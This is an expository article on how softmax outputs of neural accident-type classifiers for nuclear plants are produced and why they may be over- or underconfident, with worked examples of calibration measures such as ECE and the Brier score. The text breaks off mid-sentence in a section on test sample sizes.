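# Softmax probabilities and their calibration in accident-type classifiers

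## Accident-type classifiers and the probabilities they report

An accident-type classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that uses sensor readings from an industrial plant to identify the kind of accident that is developing. Nuclear power plants are the best-studied setting. Their control-room crews have to recognise an accident from many changing readings, and a wrong guess can delay the response or lead to the wrong one. The classifier gives each accident type a number, and the numbers add up to one. A display can then show the top accident type with a percentage, such as "coolant leak, 87 per cent". The calculation does not guarantee that 87 out of 100 such diagnoses will be right, although operators might reasonably read the percentage that way. This is true even of a classifier that nearly always names the right accident.

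A plant has far more measurable quantities than a classifier needs, so the classifier's designers choose a subset. *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* uses 41 of the 2,217 quantities that its simulator generates, selected by following the diagnosis steps in the plant's emergency procedures. The readings form a time series. A run is one whole accident, simulated or real, and the classifier typically receives a window, which is a short stretch of the run that slides forward as new readings arrive. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), which presents a nuclear diagnosis method called SCOPE, compares windows of 30, 60 and 90 time steps. Each window holds only past and present readings, since a classifier in a real control room would have no others.

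*Diagnosis and Prediction for Loss of Coolant Accidents in Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) describes a small network that sorts ruptures of a steam generator tube into five sizes. The network takes ten readings: the coolant temperatures at the core's inlet and exit, a measure of how far the coolant at the outlet is from boiling, the pressure and water level in the pressuriser (the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure), and five coolant flow rates. One layer picks out patterns across readings and time, and two more condense these into five scores. The softmax function turns the scores into what the paper calls a "probability list", and the classifier chooses the class with the largest number. A classifier for different accident types works the same way.

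This network classified the break size correctly in 24 of 25 test cases. It misclassified one 0.4 square centimetre break as the next size up. This result shows how often the size with the highest probability was correct. It doesn't show whether the probabilities were well calibrated, and a test with a single error could hardly have settled that.

### Three accidents that look alike at first

*Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* describes how water in the primary loop of a pressurised water reactor carries heat from the core under enough pressure to stay liquid. In the steam generators, the heat passes through the walls of thin tubes to a secondary loop at lower pressure, where water boils and the steam drives the turbines.

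A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is a break in the primary loop that lets cooling water escape, usually into the sealed containment building around the reactor. If emergency pumps fail to replace the lost water, the core can overheat.

In a steam generator tube rupture (SGTR), one or more of the thin tubes break and primary water leaks into the secondary loop. The leak can carry radioactive material past the containment and into the atmosphere through the steam system's relief valves.

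A main steam line break (MSLB) is a break in a pipe that carries steam from a steam generator towards the turbine. The escaping steam draws heat out of the primary loop much faster than normal and so overcools it.

The early signs overlap because all three accidents lower the pressure and water level in the pressuriser. A LOCA and an SGTR remove water from the primary loop, while an MSLB cools the water so that it shrinks. The automatic responses add to the overlap because the reactor shutdown, and the emergency pumps if they start, affect the readings in similar ways whichever accident triggered them. Readings elsewhere in the plant help distinguish the accidents. Radioactivity in the steam and a rising water level in one steam generator suggest an SGTR, and a sharp fall in one steam generator's pressure suggests an MSLB. Rising pressure in the containment suggests a LOCA, but a steam line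 that breaks inside the containment has the same effect. With a small break, these changes develop slowly, and the first few windows may contain little that distinguishes the accident types.

Accident types are partly a matter of convention. *Diagnosis and Prediction for Loss of Coolant Accidents in Nuclear Power Plants* counts steam generator tube ruptures (SGTR) as LOCA cases, which makes physical sense, since primary coolant is escaping. The SCOPE paper keeps SGTR separate from LOCA but merges hot-leg and cold-leg breaks in the primary loop into one LOCA family, on the grounds that emergency procedures depend more on a fault's mechanism than on its exact location. Every reported probability refers to a label on a list that someone chose, and a classifier without a "don't know" option must pick from that list even when the actual accident is not on it.

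### Training data from simulators

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but real accidents provide almost none. *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons: accidents are rare, and safety requirements make it impractical to stage experiments in a commercial plant. Researchers therefore use simulators, but before 2022 most had kept their simulated data private, so nobody could compare diagnosis methods on the same cases. Qi and colleagues released their data as NPPAD (nuclear power plant accident data).

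They wrote a script to operate PCTRAN, a widely used desktop simulator, and in more than 1,350 hours of computing it produced 1,217 runs of a three-loop pressurised water reactor. Each accident begins 20 seconds into operation at full power. The data contain a reading every 10 seconds, so a 30-step window covers about five minutes. A run lasts about 4,000 seconds on average. The 18 categories in the data set are normal operation and 17 accident types. LOCAs in the hot and cold legs are separate categories, as are steam line breaks inside and outside the containment and tube ruptures in two different steam generators. Other categories include a turbine trip, a loss of AC power and the unplanned withdrawal of a control rod.

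The number of runs varies widely between categories. For most accidents, the simulator, PCTRAN, has a severity setting, such as the size of the break, and the script could step through its values to make many runs. Six categories, including normal operation, have no such setting, and the SCOPE paper counts one run in each. The number of runs per category therefore depends on what was easy to vary in PCTRAN, not on how often each accident happens in a plant.

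These data differ from a real accident in other ways. Every run starts from full power. Qi and colleagues also left out accidents in which a safety system also fails, because there are too many combinations to cover. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 was roughly of this kind, though. A valve stuck open after a minor malfunction, and the instruments did not reveal it. To validate the simulator, Qi and colleagues compared a PCTRAN simulation with the surviving measurements from Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi and reported a match. This is some evidence that PCTRAN is accurate in general, but Unit 1 was a boiling water reactor, and the NPPAD data come from a simulated pressurised water reactor.

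The simulator used in *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* is a simplified one-dimensional model that cannot reproduce every accident phenomenon, but researchers accept this because it generates a lot of data quickly. *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* points out that real readings may also be noisier than simulated ones. Testing a classifier's probabilities on simulated runs therefore mainly shows how it behaves in the simulator.

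### Use in nuclear plants

Accident-type classifiers remain largely a research subject. The International Atomic Energy Agency surveyed the wider field in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) and found that most proposed applications were still in pilot phases. Some tools are in regular use, such as algorithms that help staff at several plants judge the seriousness of problems described in written condition reports. The closest thing to an accident classifier in the survey is a tool that helps operators detect faults earlier than conventional control-room equipment allows. Its developers installed it on a full-scope simulator (a working replica of a control room), and an assessment of crew performance there gave positive results.

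Real-time monitoring has progressed slowly elsewhere too. As of April 2025, a monitoring tool from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States had not yet been deployed at a commercial nuclear plant, according to a newspaper article cited in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has brought experts together to work through a hypothetical case of AI in real-time plant monitoring.

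The AI that spread through American nuclear plants in 2026 was software for documents. In August the company Atomic Canyon and several industry groups made an assistant called NIVA available across the US fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as a way for plant staff to navigate massive amounts of documents. In October IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI for their operations that year and that most had accepted. The Chinese news site IT之家 summarised the article in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*. The products described in the article mostly search records and speed up regulatory paperwork rather than control reactors. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said he did not expect AI to make decisions about running a plant in either the short or the long term.

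Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy was less cautious at an IAEA symposium in December 2025, where he suggested that AI could reduce the human share in running a plant to 5 per cent. The French engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur reported his remark with evident alarm. His figure is a hope for the future, and none of these accounts describes an accident-type classifier advising the crew of a commercial reactor today.

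### From scores to percentages

The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each accident type, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no unit. Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For K accident types with logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax output for type k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Suppose that a window from a developing accident produces logits of 4, 2 and 0:

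| Accident type | Logit | exp(logit) | Softmax output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOCA | 4 | 54.60 | 0.867 |
| SGTR | 2 | 7.39 | 0.117 |
| MSLB | 0 | 1.00 | 0.016 |

The exponentials add up to 62.99, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The display would show "LOCA, 87 per cent". The largest softmax output, here 0.867, is the classifier's confidence.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 104, 102 and 100 give the same three probabilities as 4, 2 and 0, because adding 100 to every logit multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels. If one type's logit is 2 higher than another's, that type is always about 7.4 times as probable, whatever the third logit is.

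Softmax turns any three logits, including random ones from an untrained network, into positive numbers that sum to one, so its outputs always have the form of probabilities. Determining whether 0.867 is the right number requires a comparison with actual diagnoses.

### What it means for the numbers to be right

A classifier is calibrated if, among the diagnoses to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are correct. Calibration is measured over many cases, so a single error doesn't disprove it. If the display shows "LOCA, 87 per cent" and the accident proves to be an SGTR, the 87 per cent may still have been sound, since about 13 in 100 such diagnoses should be wrong. Calibration also depends on the set of cases, so the same classifier can be calibrated on simulated runs and badly miscalibrated in a plant.

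With several accident types the definition comes in three strengths. The weakest concerns only the type that the classifier names:

P(the named type is the true one | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

Of 1,000 windows with a confidence of 0.867, about 867 should carry the right name, whichever name that is. A stricter version applies to each type separately:

P(the true type is k | p_k = p) = p, for every type k and every p.

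This covers the runners-up as well. If the SGTR entry is 0.117, then an SGTR should be under way in about 11.7 per cent of the windows with that entry, and an operator deciding whether to check for a ruptured tube depends on exactly this figure. The strictest version takes the whole vector of outputs at once:

P(the true type is k | the outputs are q₁, …, q_K) = q_k, for every type k and every possible vector.

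If the whole vector of outputs is calibrated, the three accidents should occur in the proportions 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 among windows with those outputs. A classifier calibrated in this way also meets the other two versions of calibration, but meeting either of those does not guarantee that the whole vector is calibrated.

A classifier's confidence in the accident type it names can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for individual types. Suppose a classifier labels 100 windows LOCA and 100 SGTR, all with 80 per cent confidence, and 70 of the LOCA diagnoses and 90 of the SGTR diagnoses are right. Overall, 160 of the 200 diagnoses are right, which matches the reported 80 per cent. But that confidence is 10 points too high for the LOCA diagnoses and 10 points too low for the SGTR diagnoses, so it would mislead an operator facing either accident.

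Accuracy, the share of cases in which the classifier names the right type, is a different quantity again. Consider a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 99 per cent. In 1,000 diagnoses an operator who trusted the display would expect 10 errors and would meet 100. This classifier is overconfident. One that reported 70 per cent with the same accuracy would be underconfident, and one that always reported 90 per cent would be calibrated for the named type, without a single diagnosis having changed. (The expected calibration error, a common summary measure, averages gaps of this kind over groups of cases with similar confidence.)

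A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated for the accident type it names but useless for diagnosis. If 40 per cent of the runs in a collection are loss-of-coolant accidents (LOCAs), a program that ignores the sensors and always answers "LOCA, 40 per cent" is right 40 per cent of the time, which matches the probability it reports.

Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while calibration depends on how far apart the logits are, which is determined by training. If the logits in the worked example were 8, 4 and 0 instead of 4, 2 and 0, the diagnosis would still be LOCA, but the confidence would rise from 86.7 to 98.2 per cent.

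## How training produces the softmax output, and why it can overstate certainty

A network turns sensor readings into logits by means of weights, adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, a program runs labelled windows through the network, scores each output with a formula called a loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, also known as log loss:

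loss = −log p_true

Here p_true is the softmax output for the labeled accident type, and log is the natural logarithm. In the worked example, the outputs are 0.867 for LOCA and 0.117 for SGTR, so the loss is 0.143 if the window comes from a LOCA and 2.14 if it comes from an SGTR. The loss would be zero only if the probability for the correct type were 1.

### The case for trusting softmax

Early in an accident the readings may fit several types. Suppose the training data contain many windows with exactly the same readings, of which 70 per cent come from LOCAs, 20 per cent from SGTRs and 10 per cent from MSLBs. The inputs are identical, so the network must give all of these windows the same outputs q₁, q₂ and q₃. Its average loss over them is

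L(q) = −(0.7 log q₁ + 0.2 log q₂ + 0.1 log q₃)

Outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an average loss of 0.802. More extreme outputs of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 raise it to 0.956, and more even outputs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 raise it to 0.887.

This holds for any proportions. Write π_k for the true probability of type k given the readings. The average loss is L(q) = −Σ π_k log q_k, and it exceeds the loss at the true probabilities by

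L(q) − L(π) = −Σ π_k log(q_k/π_k)

For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Putting q_k/π_k in place of t gives

Σ π_k log(q_k/π_k) ≤ Σ π_k (q_k/π_k − 1) = Σ q_k − Σ π_k = 1 − 1 = 0

So L(q) is never below L(π), and the two are equal only when every q_k equals π_k. Statisticians call such a loss proper. The argument applies to each possible window separately, so a network with the lowest possible average loss would output the true probability of every accident type and be calibrated even in the strictest sense.

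Reaching that minimum takes enough data to reveal the true proportions, a network flexible enough to express them, and an optimiser that finds the lowest loss. For the outputs to stay right in use, the accidents must also follow the same distribution as the training data. That distribution includes the proportions of accident types in the simulated runs and the simulator's errors in modelling a plant.

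Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, note that losses such as cross-entropy guarantee calibration only with unlimited data. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example of miscalibration in an inflexible model with a single input, x. Cases of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and cases of the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 below −1, exactly one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression, the simplest two-class relative of softmax, can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the curve that minimises cross-entropy is badly miscalibrated. Just below x = 1, for instance, it gives the second class a probability well over one half.

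A network doesn't need the lowest possible loss to be calibrated, however. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a classifier is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its outputs, such as turning every 0.98 into 0.90, would reduce its loss by much. Their result covers two classes, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends it to many. This condition is much easier to meet than the lowest possible loss, because a deep network could learn such an adjustment itself during training. But the condition concerns the loss on new cases, and training lowers the loss on the training cases.

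### Why the logits keep growing

In practice, almost no two windows are identical, and each has only one label. The network can learn the 70 per cent in the example only if it treats similar windows alike. A flexible network can instead learn enough detail to classify every training window correctly.

Once it does, the true type has the largest logit in every training window. Multiply all the logits by a constant c, and the output for the true type becomes

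p_true = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−c(z_true − z_j))]

where the sum runs over the other types j. Every difference z_true − z_j is positive, so a larger c shrinks every term of the sum and lowers the loss on every training window at once. The diagnoses stay the same. Applied to the logits 4, 2 and 0, the multiplication gives:

| Logits | Confidence in LOCA | Loss if LOCA is right | Loss if it is an SGTR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
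| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.143 | 2.14 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| 12, 6, 0 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.00 |

Doubling the logits lowers the loss by 0.12 when the accident is a LOCA and raises it by 1.88 when it is an SGTR. If those are the only two possibilities, doubling lowers the average loss only when more than about 94 per cent of such windows come from LOCAs. The share is 100 per cent among training windows that the network classifies without error, so doubling always lowers the loss there. Among new windows the share may be 87 per cent, in which case doubling makes the probabilities worse.

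The growth slows but never stops on its own, because the slope of the loss with respect to the true type's logit is p_true − 1, which approaches zero as confidence rises but never reaches it. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) derived the rate for linear classifiers whose training data can be separated by straight boundaries. With plain gradient descent and no penalty on large weights, the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same amount. The theorem covers any number of classes, and it also applies to the last layer of a deep network if the earlier layers have stopped changing and their outputs are separable. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends it to classifiers that also learn a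 constant offset for each class, as most do.

Soudry and colleagues then trained a deep network for far longer than usual on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the validation images were held out of training.

| Epochs | Size of weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
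| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The network made fewer mistakes on new images, but its loss on those images more than doubled. If nearly all of the final loss came from the 8.9 per cent of images it got wrong, the average loss on those was about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the correct class.

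Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained another network on the same photographs and tracked correct and incorrect classifications separately. After epoch 150, the average loss on the test images rose entirely because of the misclassified images. The outputs became more concentrated on one class for both right and wrong answers, and the expected calibration error (ECE) increased.

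"Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss" attributes miscalibration to growing weights, and its comparison of focal loss with cross-entropy supports this explanation. Focal loss multiplies each case's cross-entropy by (1 − p_true)^γ, where p_true is the probability the network assigns to the correct class and γ is a positive number chosen in advance. Cases that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore count for less. At first, the networks trained with focal loss had larger last-layer weights than the network trained with cross-entropy. Between epochs 150 and 250, as miscalibration set in, the order reversed, and the focal-loss networks ended up better calibrated. Changing the loss affects more than the weights, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate them as the cause.

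Stopping training earlier can improve calibration but make the classifier less accurate. When Mukhoti and colleagues kept the version of the cross-entropy network with the lowest ECE on validation data, its calibration on test images improved, but its error rate rose significantly. Soudry and colleagues advise developers to use the validation error to decide when to stop and to disregard a rising validation loss. This is sound advice if the classifier only has to name the class, but if its percentages appear on a control-room display, following the advice allows the probabilities to get worse unnoticed.

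### Why simulated accidents invite this

These experiments used photographs, but the mathematics applies to any training data that the network can separate, and simulated accidents are probably easier to separate than most data. A deterministic simulator produces the same readings every time it starts from the same state with the same break. All the runs in NPPAD, the public collection of simulated accidents, begin at full power, so differences in initial power can't make one accident type look like another. If the simulated sensors have little noise, the network may be able to distinguish a small LOCA from a small SGTR in the first few windows by a difference too small for any real instrument to detect.

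Confidence close to 100 per cent is then not necessarily an error on simulated runs. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that outputs near 0 and 1 are overconfident only where the readings don't determine the true class. If the tiny difference marks every simulated SGTR, the readings do determine the class, and the network will be calibrated on new simulated runs but overconfident in a plant. If the network has instead memorised accidental details of its training runs, it will be overconfident on new simulated runs too. Testing in the simulator can therefore detect memorisation, but not overconfidence that appears only in a plant.

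The data sets are easier to memorise than their size suggests. An average NPPAD run gives about 370 overlapping windows of 30 steps. The whole collection gives about 450,000 windows, but they come from only 1,217 accidents, and neighbouring windows share nearly all their readings.

### What made image classifiers overconfident

Large-scale evidence on the causes of miscalibration comes from image classification, and the findings have changed more than once. In 2005, researchers found that small neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this was no longer true of newer networks. They compared a five-layer network of 1990s design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new network was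 more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. A wide network of the same generation as the 110-layer one had an average confidence of 87 per cent on the same photographs and was right 72 per cent of the time.

Guo and colleagues found that ECE grew substantially as they added layers, and also as they widened the layers of a 14-layer network. It was higher with batch normalisation, which standardises the values passing between layers so that deep networks train more easily. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the strength that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will choose too little for good probabilities.

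All this fits the account of growing logits, since larger networks separate their training data more easily and weight decay restrains the weights. In one training run, the error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the test loss got worse. But Guo and colleagues write that "we cannot claim causality", and *h-calibration* (2025) still describes the link between overfitting and overconfidence as something researchers have hypothesised or observed.

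Size does not fully explain overconfidence. Bai and colleagues studied logistic regression under favourable conditions, where the data follow the model and there are many more cases (n) than input quantities (d). They proved that the classifier is still overconfident at every confidence level, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. With limited data, the fitted weights point in a slightly wrong direction, so noise accounts for part of a high score. Among cases with a reported probability of 0.9, the true probabilities therefore average somewhat less than 0.9. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no penalty on the weights.

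For accident data, d/n is not always small. *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* selects 41 readings, and a 30-step window of them contains 1,230 numbers, slightly more than the number of runs in NPPAD. Such a ratio is far outside the range the theorem covers, and training data are easiest to separate with straight boundaries when d/n is this large.

Adding parameters does not steadily worsen calibration either. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) solved a simplified two-layer network exactly. When they tuned the weight penalty optimally, calibration error did not consistently rise or fall as the number of parameters grew, and they describe a trade-off between calibration and accuracy.

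### Newer networks, and a second reversal

Minderer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 180 networks from 16 families, tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The best were the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, neither of which relies on convolution, the older technique of scanning an image for local patterns. Within most families, larger networks were still slightly worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues had found, but calibration varied more between families than with size.

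One explanation, from Błasiok and colleagues, is that older networks memorized small data sets, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Newer networks learn from collections so large that the two losses are nearly equal, in which case Błasiok and colleagues' theorem implies good calibration. An experiment by Minderer and colleagues does not fit this explanation well. They pretrained the same network (gave it its initial training) on collections of 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, then finished training it on ImageNet. After they corrected its average confidence, its ECE barely changed with the size of the collection (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). Longer pretraining did have an effect, following the familiar pattern of making the networks more accurate but less well calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is the main cause,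 but describe this as speculation.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three established ones, and found that the newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 per cent of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while a ViT was right 81.8 per cent of the time with an ECE of 0.038. The good result for ViT agrees with Minderer and colleagues, but ConvNeXt's higher ECE contradicts their suggestion that calibration would keep improving along with accuracy.

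The ranking changed again on medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four kinds of network to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, using data sets of 780 to about 109,000 images with two to seven classes. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were consistently better calibrated than ViT and BEiT.

Accident classifiers resemble these medical cases more than ImageNet classifiers. They have few classes and limited, uneven data, and the small networks described in nuclear studies aren't pretrained on anything comparable to millions of varied images. A nuclear developer therefore can't infer from a network's age, size or type whether its probabilities will be too high or too low.

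### How underconfidence arises

Hekler and colleagues did not establish why the newer networks understate their confidence. They list architecture, pretraining data, and training methods as possible causes. These methods include regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, and some of them are designed to lower confidence.

Label smoothing replaces the label "LOCA, 100 per cent" with a softer target. In the formula given in *probly* (2026), the true type receives (1 − ε) + ε/K and each of the other types ε/K, where K is the number of types and ε sets the strength. With three accident types and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The loss is now lowest when the true type's logit exceeds the others by log 28, or about 3.3, so the logits stop growing. But a network that fits these targets perfectly outputs 93.3 per cent even for accidents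 that the readings identify beyond doubt. More generally, if the true probability of a type is π, the loss is lowest when the network outputs (1 − ε)π + ε/K. With the same ε and K, a true 70 per cent becomes 66.3 per cent. According to *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), the method encourages a model to be less confident on all samples, including those where high confidence would be justified.

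Minderer and colleagues found the effect in practice. Only one of the model families they tested, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was trained with label smoothing, and it alone was strongly underconfident. They then trained versions of another network with different amounts of smoothing. More smoothing lowered confidence, and the amount that gave the best calibration depended on how badly they had corrupted the test images. After they applied temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's outputs, the version trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every level of corruption.

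Focal loss can have a similar effect because it is not a proper loss. Suppose there are two accident types, γ = 1, and a given set of readings means a LOCA 90 per cent of the time. The output for LOCA that minimises the average focal loss is then about 0.77.

Strong weight decay also lowers confidence. If the penalty halves the logits in the worked example to 2, 1 and 0, the confidence falls from 0.867 to 0.665, and a penalty strong enough to drive all the weights to zero would give every type a probability of one third. Guo and colleagues saw almost no sign of harm from too much weight decay in the range they tried. ECE rose slightly at the strongest settings, but they thought this might be an artefact. Their networks were so overconfident that confidence could fall a lot before it became too low.

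Whether such methods improve calibration therefore depends on how overconfident the classifier would be without them. A three-type classifier trained with ε = 0.1 might assign a probability of 93.3 per cent to its predicted type for nearly every window. It is underconfident if it is right 99 per cent of the time on new accidents, but still overconfident if it is right 85 per cent of the time.

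## Measuring calibration for each accident type

To find out whether a classifier's percentages are right, a developer must compare them with the actual types of accidents not used in training. Accident data make this difficult because there are few runs, and each one yields hundreds of nearly identical windows.

### From held-out runs to a reliability diagram

The developer sets aside whole runs for testing before cutting the runs into windows. If the developer instead shuffles the windows and then splits them, nearly every test window has a close copy in the training data, and a network that has memorised its training runs will look well calibrated.

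The SCOPE paper, *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, splits its data by run. Half of the runs go to training, 10 per cent to choosing settings, 20 per cent to a calibration set and 20 per cent to a test set. This gives 142 calibration runs and 143 test runs from four accident families: LOCA, SGTR, MSLB and feedwater line breaks. The calibration set must be separate from the test set, because a correction fitted to the test runs would work better on them than on new accidents.

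Even a split by run may make the test too easy. NPPAD's script stepped through break sizes, so the training set may include runs with breaks slightly larger and smaller than a test run's. Holding out a whole range of break sizes would be a harder test.

The classifier diagnoses each test run once, at a fixed moment, say five minutes after the accident begins. The developer records all the classifier's outputs, along with the type it names, its confidence and the true type. The developer then groups the diagnoses into bins by confidence and calculates the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin.

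A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence, with one point or bar per group. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many cases each group contains, so the counts should appear beside it.

In a made-up test of 100 runs, 80 diagnoses have a confidence of 0.98, and 72 of them are right. The other 20 have a confidence of 0.75, and 15 of them are right. The reliability diagram has one point on the diagonal, at a confidence and accuracy of 0.75, and one below it, at a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.90.

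### Expected calibration error, overall and by type

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n is the number of runs, n_m the number in group m, and acc_m and conf_m that group's accuracy and average confidence. In the example,

ECE = 0.8 × |0.90 − 0.98| + 0.2 × |0.75 − 0.75| = 0.064

The absolute value removes the sign, so an ECE of 0.064 could equally come from underconfidence. The average also hides where the gap lies. For high-risk uses Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group, here 0.08. But that figure is still an average over accident types. Suppose that among the 80 confident diagnoses the classifier names SGTR ten times and is right six times:

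| Diagnoses | Runs | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGTR, confidence 0.98 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Other types, confidence 0.98 | 70 | 66 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| All types, confidence 0.75 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0 |

Those ten SGTR diagnoses account for 0.038 of the total ECE of 0.064. Even ten diagnoses are enough to show overconfidence here. If such diagnoses were right 98 per cent of the time, four or more errors would occur in only about three of every 100,000 sets of ten. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is much less certain, since the 95 per cent interval for the true accuracy runs from 26 to 88 per cent.

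The table covers only the type that the classifier names. Class-wise ECE also checks the runners-up. It takes each type's output on every run, groups the runs by that output, and compares the average output with how often that type was the true one. In the form given in *Full-ECE* (2024), for K types,

class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_m (n_m,k / n) · |freq_m,k − p̄_m,k|

where n_m,k is the number of runs in group m for type k, freq_m,k is the share of them that really were type k, and p̄_m,k is the average output for type k.

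This measure can reveal missed accidents. Four of the 70 confident diagnoses of other types are wrong. If all four were SGTRs, then SGTRs made up 5.7 per cent of those runs, although the SGTR output was at most 0.02 in each. If the output was 0.02 in every run, the gap is under four percentage points, but the true rate is still nearly three times the reported one. That difference would matter to an operator deciding whether to rule out a ruptured tube.

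Averaging over types can also hide a problem. The ten bad SGTR diagnoses add 0.038 to the SGTR term, but only 0.013 to a class-wise ECE over three types and 0.002 over NPPAD's 18 categories. A developer should therefore publish the calibration error and a reliability diagram for each type. The overall ECE is also worth reporting because, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes, a classifier can in rare cases be calibrated for every class separately while its confidence in the predicted class is miscalibrated.

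Neither measure tests the whole vector of outputs. That would require grouping runs with similar values for all the types at once, and the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of types. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes this strictest form of calibration as almost never used in practice.

### Brier score and log loss

Two older measures need no groups. The Brier score is the squared distance between the outputs and the truth:

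Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_i,k − y_i,k)²

where p_i,k is the output for type k on run i, and y_i,k is 1 for the true type and 0 for the rest. It runs from 0 to 2. Outputs of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 for LOCA, SGTR and MSLB score 0.03 if the accident is a LOCA and 1.53 if it is an SGTR. Log loss is the cross-entropy used in training, now averaged over test runs:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_i,true

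Both scores are proper. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use a known result that splits any such score into two parts. One is the calibration error. The other is the loss that would remain if someone replaced every output with the true rate for cases with that output. The 100 runs show how unequal the parts can be. The table scores each diagnosis simply as right or wrong, so the squared error here is a two-outcome version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1:

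| Measure | Score | Due to miscalibration | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error of the confidence | 0.115 | 0.005 | 0.110 |
| Log loss of the confidence | 0.440 | 0.067 | 0.373 |

Correcting 0.98 to 0.90 would barely change the squared error, because most of it reflects how often the classifier is wrong and how poorly its confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. A classifier with a better Brier score may therefore be more accurate but worse calibrated. ECE measures only calibration, so the program that always outputs "LOCA, 40 per cent" can have an ECE of zero even though its squared error is 0.24, about twice that of the flawed classifier in the example.

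Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and has no upper limit. If the classifier gives the true type a probability of one in a million on one run out of 100, that run adds 0.138 to the average. This makes log loss good at exposing rare, extreme errors, but a single mislabelled run can dominate it.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose that a classifier makes no errors in n independent test runs. The highest error rate e still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, solves (1 − e)^n = 0.05, so

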